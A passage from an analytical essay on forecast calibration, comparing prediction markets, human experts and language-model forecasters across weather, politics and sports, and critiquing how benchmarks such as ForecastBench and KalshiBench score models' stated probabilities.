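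Seismologists do have rates for earthquakes. The world has about 17 of magnitude 7 or more in an average year, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's page *Earthquake Prediction*. If they struck independently at that rate, the chance of at least one somewhere in the world would be 1 − e^(−17/12), or about 76%, in the next month and almost 100% in the next year.

### Life outcomes and political experts

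The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone can predict the course of an individual life. The data came from a study that has followed thousands of American families since their children were born, around 2000. Teams received the records up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction from the home and a parent's layoff. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions from the 160 teams were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

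For grades, the teams had 12,942 facts about each family and trained on 2,121 children. The best score was 0.19, on a scale where predicting the average grade for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best model's typical error was only about 10% smaller than that of guessing the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, this scale is called the Brier skill score, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing it across outcomes. Only 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had seen a layoff, so forecasting the base rate gives a mean squared error of 0.056 for eviction and 0.166 for layoffs.

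To learn why so much data helped so little, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the winning model predicted. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, Charles, who reported 1.75. During the term he was reporting on, he attended an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. A girl's father died after the last survey the teams could use. Neither event was recorded in the teams' data, so no algorithm could have taken it into account.

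Lundberg and colleagues separate this irreducible error from learning error. Irreducible error is the spread among children with identical records, while learning error comes from having too few cases to learn the right average for each record. Both are large here, and reducing one tends to increase the other. More facts per child would shrink the spread, but 12,942 facts already allow more combinations than there have ever been people. The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in an announcement from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2020) that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

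Richer data may help with some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays nearly matched or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment, though only for one group of people born in Britain in 1958. Until someone shows the same for events such as an eviction, a confident forecast about one child's future deserves suspicion. A forecast of the average for ten thousand such children can be far more confident because individual differences largely average out, as they do in life insurance.

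Political experts have a poor forecasting record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions offered three possible futures, such as something rising, falling or staying about the same. On average the experts did little better than if they had assigned each future a probability of one third, and they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. They were also overconfident. Events they called nearly certain failed to happen more often than their estimates implied.

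If a simple rule beats the experts, some of the outcomes were predictable and the experts failed to predict them. People therefore overstate that result when they take it to mean that politics is unpredictable. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which Le cites, found that structured teams of forecasters could be well calibrated on geopolitical questions.

Traders with money at stake also did well in the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared daily Brier scores for the presidential race. Four markets without a tight cap on investment scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. The national race has a single outcome, so this gap is weaker evidence of skill than its size suggests. A forecaster who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25 whoever won.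 One who said 59% for Trump every day would have scored 0.168 when he won, but 0.348 if he had lost.

The state contests add less evidence than the same number of independent contests would, because Trump won all seven battleground states and polling errors tend to run the same way across states. The ranking reversed in 24 House districts where traders had staked under $250,000 in total. There, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than the exchange Kalshi, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi also supplied the trading data for the study. Crane and Strumpf make a fair case that markets can beat polling models where enough money is at stake, but one election year can't establish how well calibrated political prices are.

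### Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Le's study of prediction markets is better suited to that question because it covers weather and politics with one method. It draws on 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts, up to the end of 2025. The main data set comes from Kalshi, a federally regulated US market, and data from Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, served as a check.

Le sorted Kalshi's trades by six subjects, nine spans of time before the contract closed and four trade sizes, then estimated a recalibration slope for each of the 216 resulting cells. He left out contracts that had hardly traded and prices below 5 cents or above 95, where a one-cent change has an outsized effect on the odds. About 194 million trades remained across the two exchanges. The table gives Kalshi's slopes by subject and time, with all trade sizes together. A slope above 1 means prices were underconfident,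 and a slope below 1 means they were overconfident.

| Time before close | Politics | Sports | Crypto | Finance | Weather | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 24–48 hours | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 2 days–1 week | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
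| 1 week–1 month | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

A price of 75 cents implies odds of 3 to 1, and raising those odds to the power of the slope gives the adjusted odds. For a political contract a few days before it closes, 3^1.83 is about 7.5, or a probability of 88%. For a weather contract in its last hour, 3^0.69 is about 2.1, or 68%. These calculations ignore the intercept. The average intercept is almost exactly zero in politics, but in weather it is −0.15, which would lower the 68% to about 65%.

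Le also fitted a curve that assumes only that a higher price never means a lower chance. With all horizons pooled, a price of 75 cents corresponded to an 89% chance in politics and a 69% chance in weather. In sports, crypto, finance and entertainment, it corresponded to between 74% and 78%, close to the 75% that the price implies.

The crowd therefore hedged too much on politics and too little on short-range weather. This can be true even though eclipses are easier to predict than elections, because a slope measures only whether prices match how predictable events are. Exchanges also have little reason to list a contract on an eclipse. Kalshi's weather contracts typically depend on whether a reading will pass a threshold, and only 24% of them resolved yes. A trader who knows tomorrow's high to within two degrees may still have no idea whether it will pass a threshold in the middle of that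 range.

The political prices were the worst calibrated but also the most informative. Their expected calibration error was 0.117, against 0.016 for weather, but their Brier score was better, at 0.119 against 0.172. Le's figures imply a skill of about 0.51 for politics and 0.25 for weather. Political traders separated likely events from unlikely ones very well but priced both too close to 50%, so moving their prices away from 50% would have improved the score further. Recalibration could barely have improved the weather prices, because their main weakness was low resolution, meaning that they separated likely events from unlikely ones less well.

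Le suggests that political traders with opposing convictions keep prices near the middle, and that weather traders overreact when a forecast predicts a storm. The data don't directly support either explanation, because they record trades but not what traders believed. Trading fees are a poor explanation, since they averaged about the same in politics as in sports.

### How far the market evidence goes

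The number of trades makes the study look more precise than it is. Thousands of trades on one election share one outcome, and all of Kalshi's political trades in the analysis of trade size come from about 850 events. Once Le allowed for this, his standard errors grew to roughly 50 times what they would be if every trade were independent, and about half of the variation among the 216 slopes was noise. The slope for politics was still 0.11 above the average, and the slope for weather was 0.07 below it. Both differences are clearly distinguishable from zero, but they are much smaller than one would expect from comparing 1.83 with 0.69.

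The slopes also depend on how trades are weighted. Those in the table count a trade of 1,000 contracts a thousand times. When Le counted every trade once, the political slope for two days to a week before the close fell by 0.54, to about 1.3. At that slope, a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 81%, which is still underconfident but much less so than the 88% implied by the weighted slope. On Kalshi, large political trades had a slope of 1.74 and single-contract trades 1.19. The difference was smaller on Polymarket, and it could be zero once Le allowed for many trades belonging to the same market. The difference may therefore be specific to Kalshi, so it is weak evidence that big bettors in general distort political prices.

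The underconfidence itself also appears on Polymarket, where the political slope averaged 1.45 over the horizons with usable timestamps. It remained when Le kept only the 2,859 Kalshi contracts that traded at every stage from over a month out to the last day. The evidence for the weather result is much weaker. Polymarket has almost no weather contracts, and the slopes for Kalshi's weather contracts changed substantially when Le kept only the long-lived ones. Those slopes probably depend as much on how the exchange designs its contracts as on how people judge the weather.

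Slopes also varied within politics. They ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, depending on the horizon, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration's actions. A correction that suits the first group would make some prices in the second less accurate.

Time before the outcome matters at least as much as the subject. In Le's breakdown of the differences among slopes, time alone accounts for 30%, subject alone for 15%, and the particular combination of the two for another 26%. Weather prices were too extreme within two days of the outcome and too cautious before that, so making all weather forecasts more cautious would improve forecasts of tomorrow's temperature but worsen forecasts of next week's.

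These slopes correct the prices set by one group of traders on one exchange. Tetlock's experts were overconfident about politics, while Kalshi's traders were underconfident, so the subject alone doesn't determine which way a forecaster will err. A language model's training text includes both punditry and market reports, and the only way to tell which group the model resembles is to check its own forecasts.

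## Live tournaments of language models

Past events are a poor test of a language model's forecasts, because the model may have read how they turned out. A model whose training text runs to early 2025 can name the winner of the 2024 US presidential election from memory with 99% confidence and receive an excellent score. Asking it to pretend it is still October 2024 does not ensure that it ignores what it learned later, as Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-SoccerArena*.

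If a language model had already seen the outcomes of past events, testing it on them would badly distort a comparison between eclipses and elections. An almanac already gives the dates of eclipses, so knowing the outcome adds nothing to that forecast, but it turns an honest 60% for an election into 100%. The model could then seem equally sure and equally right about both. Organisers of live tournaments avoid this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. They then have to wait for results, so most of their evidence concerns events no more than a few weeks or months ahead.

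### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest of yes-or-no questions. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated series, including armed conflict events, economic statistics, share prices and temperature readings. The other half are market questions, taken from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

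The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that they still outperformed every model, including the best, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

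"Indistinguishable" here means that the institute could not reject the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't show that they are equal, because a test can miss a real difference when there is little data, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. The institute lists overlapping confidence intervals among its caveats and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

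Another caveat is that the human forecasts date from July 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that this makes the comparison an extrapolation. It added in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-off round would also go out of date.

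Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI at times put it below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but this is weak evidence that certainty was justified. A forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than one of 92% only if the true chance is above 96%, and one cut cannot show that it was.

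### Systems that stay close to the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the source platform's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can do fairly well by repeating that price. According to Good Judgment, the institute had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

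*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a model would get on ForecastBench by copying the market price in its prompt. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty, so higher is better and answering 50% every time gives 50. In August 2026, copying would have scored about 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying.

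Dominus' headline figure is less favorable to the entries. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for the number of tests. The test compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the entries were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, so the count of 204 is fairer.

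The institute also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Those medians pool many runs, so the newest models may do better without the price. Still, a chatbot asked about an obscure vote, with no price supplied and web search off, is unlikely to match the accuracy at the top of the leaderboard.

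This does not prove that the leading systems copy the market price. A forecaster who reads the same news as the traders will often make a forecast close to their price, and Dominus makes no claim about how the entrants arrive at their numbers. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that the price on the due date is the right benchmark because tournament systems have tools. It also publishes a leaderboard that leaves out models given the price. Dominus mainly objects to how other people quote the results.

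A system that copies a market price takes on the traders' level of confidence as well as their accuracy. In Le's data, political prices on Polymarket, one of ForecastBench's sources, were too close to 50%. A system that copied such prices would be too cautious about politics because of the market, not because of how language models handle uncertainty.

### What an overall score cannot show

ForecastBench's leaderboard has a score for dataset questions, a score for market questions and the average of the two. Neither category is purely physical or social. Dataset questions mix temperatures with share prices and conflict. Market questions have included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, though Good Judgment considers both to be dataset questions in effect. The individual forecasts are public, so a researcher could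 score the temperature questions separately.

Without separate scores for physical and social predictions, the overall score doesn't show whether a system handles the two differently. Suppose half the questions are about temperatures and half about conflict. A system with Brier scores of 0.10 on temperatures and 0.20 on conflict has the same average, 0.15, as a system with those scores reversed.

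Splitting the Brier score by subject would still not show whether a system hedges too much or too little. If a certain kind of event happens 80% of the time, a system that always says 70% scores 0.17, and so does one that always says 90%, though the first should hedge less and the second more. Telling them apart requires measuring calibration within each subject, not just accuracy.

Forecasters can have a good overall record and still be poorly calibrated on one subject, such as AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since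 events with a 5% chance do happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are a calibration fault, which an average over all subjects can hide. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a more direct comparison since 2024. Its *FutureEval* (2026) combines a leaderboard of models that all get the same prompt, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and forecasts by professionals chosen for their track records. The bots are programs that typically search for news, put a question to one or more language models and submit a forecast.

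*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half, and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then pooled the forecasts of a team of ten bots. It chose the bots with the best results on the other questions, so that a bot could not join the team through lucky answers on the 99.

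For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 60%, if every question had gone like the average.

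| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and has not been since. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for summer 2026, which is practically no evidence of a gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on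 social and political questions.

FutureEval's questions range from elections and company results to climate and natural science, but the spring report breaks the results down only by format. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple choice and +3.47 on questions that ask for a number. These scores can't stand in for scores by subject, because the formats don't separate physical questions from social ones. One numeric question asked for the average price of petrol in the United States in April, and one multiple-choice question asked how warm March 2026 would rank globally.

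A breakdown of the spring season by subject would have been too noisy to use. Metaculus lists 17 subject categories, so the 99 shared questions average about six per category. The 95% margin of error on the average score over all 99 questions was ±3.6 points. If scores vary as much within a category as they do overall, the margin for six questions would be about ±15 points, wider than the gap between bots and professionals in most seasons. Metaculus would have to pool several seasons to learn whether its bots are weaker on politics than on the climate.

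Metaculus also runs its own bots, and on yes-or-no questions it prompts them to give the status quo extra weight, whatever the subject. This is sensible when forecasting whether a government will fall by the end of the month, but less obviously useful when forecasting whether tomorrow's temperature will pass a threshold. The overall scores would not show whether the advice makes forecasts on some subjects underconfident or overconfident.

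### Confidence in football forecasts

The 2026 men's football World Cup gave researchers 104 comparable matches in under six weeks. In two of their studies, they asked models for a confidence figure as well as a forecast, and the results seem to conflict.

In *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026), ten AI assistants predicted the whole tournament before it began. The assistants' average confidence was essentially uncorrelated with the share of group-stage results they got right (r = −0.06). But their scores ranged only from 42 to 46 correct results out of 72, which left little variation in accuracy for confidence to correlate with.

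It is also unclear whether the assistants' confidence applied to the exact score or only to the result, meaning a win for either side or a draw. Each assistant attached one number to a predicted scoreline. GPT-5.5's confidence averaged 62.7%, and it picked the right result in 62.5% of matches but the exact score in only 8.3%. Its average would look very well calibrated as confidence in the result, but far too high as confidence in the exact score. Shianifar and Faiud therefore don't treat these figures as a test of calibration.

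Comparing matches within one model is more informative. Schröder and colleagues collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models, with and without web search and at three times before each match. Each forecast included probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and a separate rating of the model's overall confidence from 0 to 1. Models use this rating scale differently, so the researchers ranked the ratings separately for each model and set of conditions before comparing groups. From the least to the most confident group, the share of matches in which the model's most likely outcome occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%, and the Brier score fell from 0.620 to 0.423. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667.

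The models' confidence therefore roughly followed the predictability of the match, probably because some matches are lopsided and the models can identify them. Schröder and colleagues never defined the confidence rating as a probability for the models, so a rating of 0.7 does not mean that the forecast will be right 70% of the time. The outcome probabilities were the better guide. Averaged over the seven models, they broadly matched how often each outcome happened, with no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence.

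Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found underconfidence. They ran four assistants with web search on the same 104 matches, and every assistant's top picks won more often than its stated probabilities implied. The tournament's results may explain this, because favourites to whom the betting market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, so anyone who trusted the odds would also have looked underconfident. The assistants' probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, and none had a better Brier score than the market. With only one tournament, it is hard to tell whether the assistants generally hedge on football or this World Cup just had few upsets.

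All three studies cover a single social subject, so they offer no comparison with physical predictions. But they show that a model's confidence can vary usefully within a subject. Using one fixed level of hedging for all football matches would discard that information.

### US political events

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has gathered AI forecasts of events that, unlike football matches, are rare or unprecedented, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts from AI companies with those of political scientists and people on Metaculus.

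The forecasters agreed that officials were extremely unlikely to block the certification of any midterm result over claims of fraud or foreign interference. They disagreed about whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede, which the AI systems thought more likely than the Metaculus forecasters did. The AI systems were more optimistic about US democracy, which experts rated at 60 out of 100 in July 2026. Metaculus forecasters expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while the AI companies Mantic and FutureSearch each predicted 56.

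Some of these gaps may come from timing. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and FutureSearch's to between 7 and 27 July, while the Metaculus probabilities are from 11 August. The page records which questions had resolved by 19 August, well before the November midterms, so it cannot show which midterm forecasts were right. It also has no physical questions for comparison.

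Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' probabilities because they have a record of predicting more harm to democracy than occurs. The correction is based on how the same kind of forecaster did on the same kind of event, not on a general view that politics is uncertain. Bright Line Watch publishes the AI forecasts as the companies supplied them. Correcting those forecasts in a similar way would require a comparable record, which will take time to build because the events are rare. Of the 37 possible signs of democratic erosion that Metaculus was tracking for 2025 and 2026, eleven had occurred by the July report.

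## Benchmarks that separate weather from politics

Some researchers test models on questions that have already resolved, so they don't have to wait for outcomes and can more easily report scores by subject. Li and colleagues have the largest weather sample among these studies. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets and gave six models only the question, without search or market prices. About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on the later questions for four of the study's nine categories.

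| Category (questions) | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (115) | 0.126 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.171 |
| Politics (64) | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.205 |
| Geopolitics (34) | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| Sports (243) | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.216 |

The first four models are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Three of them scored between 0.123 and 0.129 on weather and between 0.179 and 0.219 on politics. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, did equally well on both, but it was scored on fewer questions (91 on weather and 48 on politics) because Li and colleagues could not extract a probability from some of its replies.

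The low weather scores in the table may come mostly from the way Polymarket words its weather questions, so the table may not be evidence that Claude's confidence suits weather questions better than political ones.

### What a low weather score means

Polymarket splits a city's high temperature for the day into ranges, or buckets, and traders bet on each separately. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling the cheap outer buckets with the expensive central ones can hide opposite errors. The buckets also affect the Brier score. If a day has seven buckets, one question in seven resolves yes. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and gives each bucket a probability of 1/7 will score 1/7 × 6/7 = 0.122, about the same as the best Claude model.

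Li and colleagues do not report what share of the weather questions resolved yes. If it was 15%, the base-rate forecast would score 0.128, and Sonnet 4.5, at 0.126, would have almost no skill. If it was 24%, as for the Kalshi weather contracts in Le's data, the base-rate forecast would score 0.182, and Sonnet 4.5 would have a skill score of 0.31. The politics scores have the same problem, so we can't tell from the table which subject the models forecast better.

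A model without search also has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. At best, it has learned the usual temperatures for the city and season, and that any single narrow range is unlikely to contain the high. It should therefore give most buckets a low probability, but doing so is much closer to applying a base rate than to forecasting the weather.

Even a real difference in skill would not necessarily mean a difference in calibration. Li and colleagues separate calibration from resolution using the Murphy decomposition, but only for Opus and only with all subjects pooled. On the later questions, miscalibration accounts for 0.012 of the 0.193 score, and most of the rest comes from the uncertainty of the outcomes. This calibration error is small, but opposite errors on weather and politics could partly cancel in a pooled figure.

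The samples are small too. If scores vary as much within a subject as they do overall, the 95% margin of error on the gap between weather and politics is about ±0.06. The gap is 0.057 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.056 for Opus 4.1 and 0.090 for Opus 4.6, so only the last is clearly outside the margin. If the sample includes several buckets for the same city and day, the margin is wider, because their outcomes depend on one another.

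Scores on such small samples are unstable. Geopolitics was the best subject for Opus 4.1, at 0.102, and the worst for Opus 4.6, at 0.229, on the same 34 questions. That difference could come from just five questions on which Opus 4.1 gave the actual outcome 95% and Opus 4.6 gave it 5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subject matters far more than the choice of Claude model. Sonnet 4.5's scores differ by 0.069 between its best and worst subjects, while upgrading from one Claude version to the next changed the overall score by at most 0.009. They may be right, but choosing the best and worst of several small categories exaggerates the spread, and so do differences in the share of questions that resolved yes.

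### Could the models have known the outcomes?

Li and colleagues call the later half of their questions, which resolved after 30 June 2025, "post-cutoff", meaning that they resolved after the models' training data end. Among the four Claude models, this is fully true only of Opus 4.1, whose cutoff is March 2025. The estimated or published cutoffs for the others are July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Of the 1,152 later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered, 488 resolved before its cutoff, so its training data could have included the answers.

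Sonnet 4.6 probably gained little from any exposure to the outcomes. It did no better on the same questions than Sonnet 4.5, which could not have seen most of those outcomes. Every Claude model also scored worse on the older questions, whose outcomes it had the most opportunity to learn, than on the newer ones. The older questions were slightly harder because their outcomes were closer to an even split, but a model that remembered the answers would still have scored well on them.

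Memory is an especially poor explanation for the weather scores. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recall 100 Kalshi events from before their training cutoffs. The models remembered entertainment best and did badly on both weather and politics. Typical questions in those two subjects were about the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023 and President Biden's approval rating the next day. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in both subjects, but almost everything they recalled about them was wrong. These questions were probably hard because they required an exact figure for an exact date, which rarely appears often enough in training text for a model to learn it. Whether the event was physical or social made little difference.

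Opus 4.1, the only Claude model with no overlap, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.179 on politics, so the pattern does not depend on leaked outcomes. But its best score was on geopolitics, a social subject.

### Climate and elections on Kalshi

A second benchmark supplies the missing base rates, though with far fewer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the exchange Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 of them, all resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data end. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier score of 0.227, and was the only model to beat the base-rate forecast for the whole set.

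For each category, Nel gives the share of questions that resolved yes and Claude's scores. These figures are enough to calculate Claude's skill in each category. A skill of 0 means Claude scored the same as a forecast that always gives the category's base rate.

| Category | Questions | Resolved yes | Base-rate forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and weather | 9 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.229 | −0.03 |
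| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.165 | 0.172 | −0.04 |
| Politics and companies | 85 | 55% | 0.247 | 0.265 | −0.07 |
| Sports | 83 | 35% | 0.227 | 0.193 | 0.15 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.19 |

Nel's breakdown leaves out politics and companies, the second and fourth largest categories. The 0.265 in the table is what remains after subtracting every other category from Claude's total, so it combines politics and companies.

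Claude's Brier scores were much better on elections than on climate, the reverse of the Polymarket pattern, but base rates explain nearly all of the difference. Claude was slightly worse than the base-rate forecast on both subjects, and its skill came from sports and entertainment.

The base-rate forecast is a demanding standard because it uses hindsight. Nobody could have known in advance that exactly 5 of the 24 election questions would resolve yes. A forecaster who gave every question 40%, the share for the whole set, would have scored 0.202 on elections and 0.227 on climate. Claude's score of 0.172 on elections is clearly better. Its forecasts seem to reflect the fact that election contracts usually resolve no, perhaps because many name one candidate out of several, but they didn't distinguish the contracts that would resolve yes. Claude had no such advantage on climate.

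Nine climate questions are too few to show much. If one 80% forecast had been wrong instead of right, the average would have risen by (0.64 − 0.04) / 9, or about 0.067, which is nearly ten times the gap between Claude and the base-rate forecast.

### A confidence figure with two meanings

KalshiBench has a more serious fault, which affects the other four models much more than Claude. The prompt required each model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer is "yes". A model that assigns an event a 10% chance should therefore answer "no" and write 10. But people usually state their confidence in the answer they have just given, and a model that did the same would write 90. This would be scored as a 90% forecast that the event will happen. If the event didn't happen, the model would receive a penalty of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

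Nel's tables contain strong signs that this happened. A model that followed the instruction should have given about as many figures below 50% as "no" answers. The last column of the table below is each model's average confidence in its answers minus its accuracy.

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | Reported calibration error | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 5 points |
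| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 15 points |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%. If these figures were the probability of each event, it predicted that at least 230 events would not happen while giving each at least an even chance of happening. The figures are much more likely to be its confidence in its own answers. This is an inference from the totals, and only the individual replies could confirm it. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have used both meanings. Claude's count of "no" answers nearly matches its count of figures below 50%, so its scores by subject are probably sound.

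The last column largely avoids the problem because Nel's averages treat 10 and 90 alike, as 90% confidence in one outcome or the other. By that measure, every model was still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 percentage points, not the 40 that its calibration error suggests. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, citing GPT-5.2 in particular. The three models that Nel describes as reasoning-enhanced have the largest gaps in the last column, but the evidence is far weaker than the reported errors suggest, and the five models also differ in many other ways.

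Karkar and Chopra (2026) have a similar problem in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They asked four models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, without saying whether the confidence referred to "yes" or to the answer given. They then scored it as the probability of "yes". The problem is visible in GPT-4.1's geopolitics results. It answered 88% of the questions correctly, but its Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving a probability of 50% every time.

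No set of probabilities that agrees with those answers could score so badly. If a model answers correctly and its probability is on the same side of 50% as its answer, the penalty is at most 0.25. If it answers wrongly, the penalty is at most 1. With 88% of answers correct, the worst possible score is

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

So for at least some questions, the number Karkar and Chopra scored must have contradicted the model's answer. The most likely cause is again that GPT-4.1 was reporting confidence in its own answer. The meaning of the number varies across the paper's examples. In one, a model answers that the S&P 500 stock index will not pass a certain level and gives 0.34, which makes sense only as the probability of "yes". In another, a model answers that US tariffs on China will not exceed 150% and gives 0.85, which Karkar and Chopra describe as high confidence in that "no".

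This mistake can create false differences between subjects. Suppose a model always reports confidence in its own answer. The scoring is correct when the model answers "yes" but reverses the forecast when it answers "no". The model will therefore look badly overconfident on a subject where most questions resolve no, such as Kalshi's elections, but not on one with many correct "yes" answers. The apparent difference would come from the share of "no" answers, not from how the model handles uncertainty.

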